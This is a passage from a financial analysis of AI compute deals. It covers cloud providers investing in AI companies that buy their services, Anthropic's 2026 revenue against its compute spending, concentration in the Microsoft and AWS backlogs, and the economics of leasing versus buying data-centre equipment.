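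Critics say these arrangements inflate demand. Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the provider's services. The provider records $10 billion of revenue and, at AWS's margin of 39%, $3.9 billion of profit. The investment doesn't reduce that profit, because the provider records it as an asset. In effect, the provider has spent $6.1 billion on electricity, equipment and staff time to get $10 billion of shares. Its investors may then see the growing sales as evidence of enough demand to build more data centres, even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

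The arrangement also concentrates the provider's risk. If the AI company fails, the provider loses both its investment and a large customer, and is left with data centres it built for that customer.

The best reply to the concern that suppliers are funding their own sales is that revenue from end customers more than covers Anthropic's compute bill. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion of revenue and spent $18.9 billion on compute. Most of that revenue came from businesses that can stop buying at any time. The $41 billion that suppliers invested in the May and November deals is less than 5% of Anthropic's commitments, so they can't be funding most of their own future sales.

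That reply works well for the compute Anthropic has bought so far, but it is weaker for the compute it has contracted to buy, because the customers who would pay for most of it don't exist yet. It is also weaker for OpenAI, whose adjusted costs in the third quarter were about twice its revenue, so investors were paying for a large part of its compute. Some end customers depend on investors too, because many of the businesses that buy the most AI per employee are start-ups spending venture capital.

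Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders, customers and competitors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could serve their own AI products first when compute is short, and could learn about Anthropic's plans from what it orders.

### The cloud providers' backlog

Cloud providers record the same contracts as backlog, the work that customers have ordered but not yet received, and cite it as a reason to keep building. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows its commercial backlog rising from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion three months later. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure, announced during those months, is large enough to explain the whole increase.

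OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $627 billion backlog in early 2026, or about $280 billion, according to Rallies' *Microsoft Backlog Hits $627B, Azure Growth Steady at 39%, AI Revenue Soars*. If OpenAI paid only half of that, Microsoft would lose orders worth a little more than a year of Azure's current revenue. Amazon looks less exposed to any one customer. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion is 19% of AWS's $578 billion backlog, if the backlog includes all of it. However, AWS also sells to OpenAI and other AI companies.

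CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that when an analyst asked about this concentration in October 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the backlog covered "numerous products" and "customers of all sizes". The backlog did not yet include the $250 billion. Two months later, nearly half of the backlog probably came from one customer. On the October call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said the company did not want, in the long term, a business in which all the demand was for one kind of service. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports him adding that each time Microsoft turned such work down, he felt better the next day.

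Selling to several AI companies spreads the risk less than it seems to, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to many of the same customers. A fall in AI prices could hurt both at once.

### Renting and owning

Renting computing capacity has let Anthropic grow extremely fast without tying up much capital. It spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of 2026, while Amazon expects to invest about $220 billion over the whole year. Suppliers raised the money, built the data centres and took the risk of delays.

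Anthropic is moving partway towards owning its computing equipment. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic arranges its own equipment. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, and reports that Anthropic will buy the chips in some cases and lease them in others. Forlini puts the rent under these five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic expects the programme to save money over time and reduce its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS keeps 39% of its revenue as operating profit, so the savings could be large, although a customer of Anthropic's size probably gets a better price than most.

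Renting equipment is more flexible than buying it only if the renter can cancel. Suppose a company needs $50 billion of equipment that lasts five years. A supplier that wants a 10% return would charge about $13.2 billion a year to rent it out. After two years, the company no longer needs the equipment. If it had bought the equipment, it could sell it for 30% of the original price.

| Arrangement | Cost if the company needs it for five years | Cost if the need ends after two years |
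|---|---|---|
| Buying | $50 billion | $35 billion |
| Lease without a right to cancel | $66 billion | $66 billion |
| Lease with 90 days' notice | $66 billion | about $30 billion |

Buying looks cheapest over five years partly because the table leaves out the return that investors require on the $50 billion. The difference in the last column matters more. A company with a lease it can't cancel carries nearly all of an owner's risk but has no equipment to sell or borrow against. If the contract allows, it can try to reduce the loss by renting out spare capacity. In reality, a supplier would charge more for the right to cancel.

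Anthropic has signed both short-notice and long-term contracts. An earlier agreement with SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month, and either company could end it with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic could have left by paying about $3.75 billion for the notice period, but SpaceX could also have taken the capacity back during a shortage. Anthropic also signed a twenty-year lease at a data-centre campus in Kentucky, which will outlast several generations of chips.

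Reselling equipment or capacity would bring in the least when demand for AI has fallen, which is also when a company would most need to resell it. If Anthropic had too much compute for this reason, OpenAI and others would probably be trying to get rid of theirs too. Cloud providers are better placed because they can move some equipment to other customers or to their own products. Google can use spare TPUs for search and advertising, while Anthropic could use its spare capacity only for Claude.

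Suppliers might help Anthropic through a bad period out of self-interest. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could have to repay lenders while the chips stood idle. Broadcom might prefer to accept a lower rent, and so might other suppliers that had no other customer for the capacity. But they would probably ask for something in return, such as new shares at a low price, which would reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company.
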